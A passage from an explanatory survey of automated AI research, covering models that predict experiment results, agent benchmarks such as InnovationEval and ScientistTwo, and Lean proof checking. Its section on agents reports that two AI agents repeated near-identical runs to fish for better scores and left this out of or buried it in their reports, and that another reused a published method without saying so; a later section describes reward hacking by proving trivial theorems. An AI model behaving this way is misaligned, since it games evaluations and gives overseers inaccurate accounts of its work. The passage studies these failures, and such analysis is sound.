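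Giving the model earlier results improved its predictions much more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding earlier results to the prompt at low effort increased it to 0.89. Results from other settings also helped, but less. Among 13 models, the worst predictor with earlier results did better than the best one without them.

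These predictions were far more accurate than the review scores in the Stanford studies, which barely predicted how ideas would turn out. The task was also narrower, since each idea was a specific change to a known program and its result was a single number. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a small model on logs of past runs to predict what a machine learning program will output, including whether it will crash.

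Lin and colleagues had Qwen3.8 27B propose ideas and GPT-6 Sol predict their results, with 100 real results in its prompt. The reward was the predicted gain, plus a bonus for kinds of ideas that were rare in the same batch. A repeated idea ranked below every valid new one. Three times during training, the program ran some of the ideas with the highest predictions and added the real results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt. The whole procedure took 200 real experiments.

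The researchers then ran the ideas each model proposed for new tasks. Each model wrote four ideas for each starting situation. The table shows the results for ordinary language models. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Model that proposed the ideas | Average gain | Best of four ideas | Ideas that made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
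| Qwen3.8 27B, untrained, with 300 real results in its prompt | 4.0 | 16.5 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 real results in its prompt | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, trained on predictions | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

Here training improved both the average idea and the best one, unlike in Si and colleagues' experiment. The bonus for rare ideas may have helped, but the two experiments also used different models and rewards. The best of four ideas is also easier to improve than the best of 128, because the best of four depends more on how good a typical idea is.

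The loop would have failed without fresh results. In a comparison run, GPT-6 Sol kept the same 100 results throughout. It correctly predicted which of two ideas would do better 72% of the time early in training, but only 37% of the time by step 128, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy fell because the ideas had shifted towards those it overrated. With fresh results, its accuracy at step 128 was 61%.

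One overrated idea was a change to the optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts the weights. The predictor predicted that it would help the NanoChat family of models, but it harmed them in a real run. In the comparison run, the share of NanoChat ideas that proposed this change rose from 30% to 79%. In the main run, the share fell to 8% after the program tested the change and added the result to the prompt. Rentschler and Roberts had found something similar in mathematics, where showing the judge correct answers to a small share of problems kept training stable.

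Testing the highest-rated ideas produced an average gain of 17.1, compared with 10.8 for a random selection. Errors about highly rated ideas do the most damage because training is about to make those ideas more common. Some of the difference in gains may be chance, since using 100 extra results from before training began, unrelated to the model's new ideas, gave an average gain of 14.8.

### Agents that report their own experiments

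In these loops, a fixed program ran the experiments and recorded the scores. An AI agent that does a whole research project also decides which experiments to run and what to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of such agents. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the agents had never seen. In the published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

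GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods at similar running times. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part of its method from existing ones. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a higher score. Their reasoning shows that they knew the effect this would have, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both reports also described the agents' own inventions at length, though these contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier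 work the agents relied on.

Repeating an experiment and keeping only the best score can make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 16 runs will on average look 1.77 points better than the method really is. An experiment provides an external signal only if someone takes all the runs into account, or repeats the best one and reports the new score.

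GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither matched its result. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method, without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short of the paper's result when Epoch gave it the paper's text. These results cover only one invention, and agents might do better or worse on others.

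A Google system appears far more successful. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their program problems from 107 papers at leading machine learning conferences. It beat the published method on 86 of them, and the average improvement was 25%. The program looks for weaknesses in the published method, has a model rank possible remedies by novelty, and tests the top ones on part of the benchmark before trying all of it. It uses the results to improve the ideas, then writes a paper and runs further experiments in response to a simulated reviewer.

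The two results don't conflict, because improving a known method in any way is easier than matching a specific advance without having seen it. ScientistTwo also keeps adjusting an idea until it beats the published score on the full benchmark, so the final score partly reflects luck. The experiments do provide evidence that many of its methods work. But only automated reviewers graded the papers, so the claims that the work is novel and worth publishing rest on the judgment of models.

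### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stricter test. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and the computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A wrong proof fails every time it is checked, so an agent has no random variation to exploit.

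With such a checker, it is worth generating a very large number of attempts. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a valid proof of some theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 attempts, and Lean will identify it. Lean can also check very long proofs.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If that statement differs from what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, a correct proof may establish the wrong result. People therefore have to check the statement and the definitions it depends on, which is much less work than checking the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, but it already has a formal statement in Lean, written as part of a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

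People had also chosen the question, because of what they would learn about prime numbers from a proof. Lean's verdict doesn't measure how much a proof would teach them. Lean would give the same verdict to a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, of the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes, or of the sum of two large numbers. A model that wrote its own theorems and trained on Lean's verdicts could therefore get a perfect reward by proving only sums.

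A developer could reward the model for harder theorems, as self-play programs do, but a hard theorem may interest no one. Someone has to judge whether it answers a question mathematicians care about or its proof contains an idea they can use elsewhere. If the model makes that judgment too, the loop's only external check is on whether the theorems are true, not whether they are worth proving.
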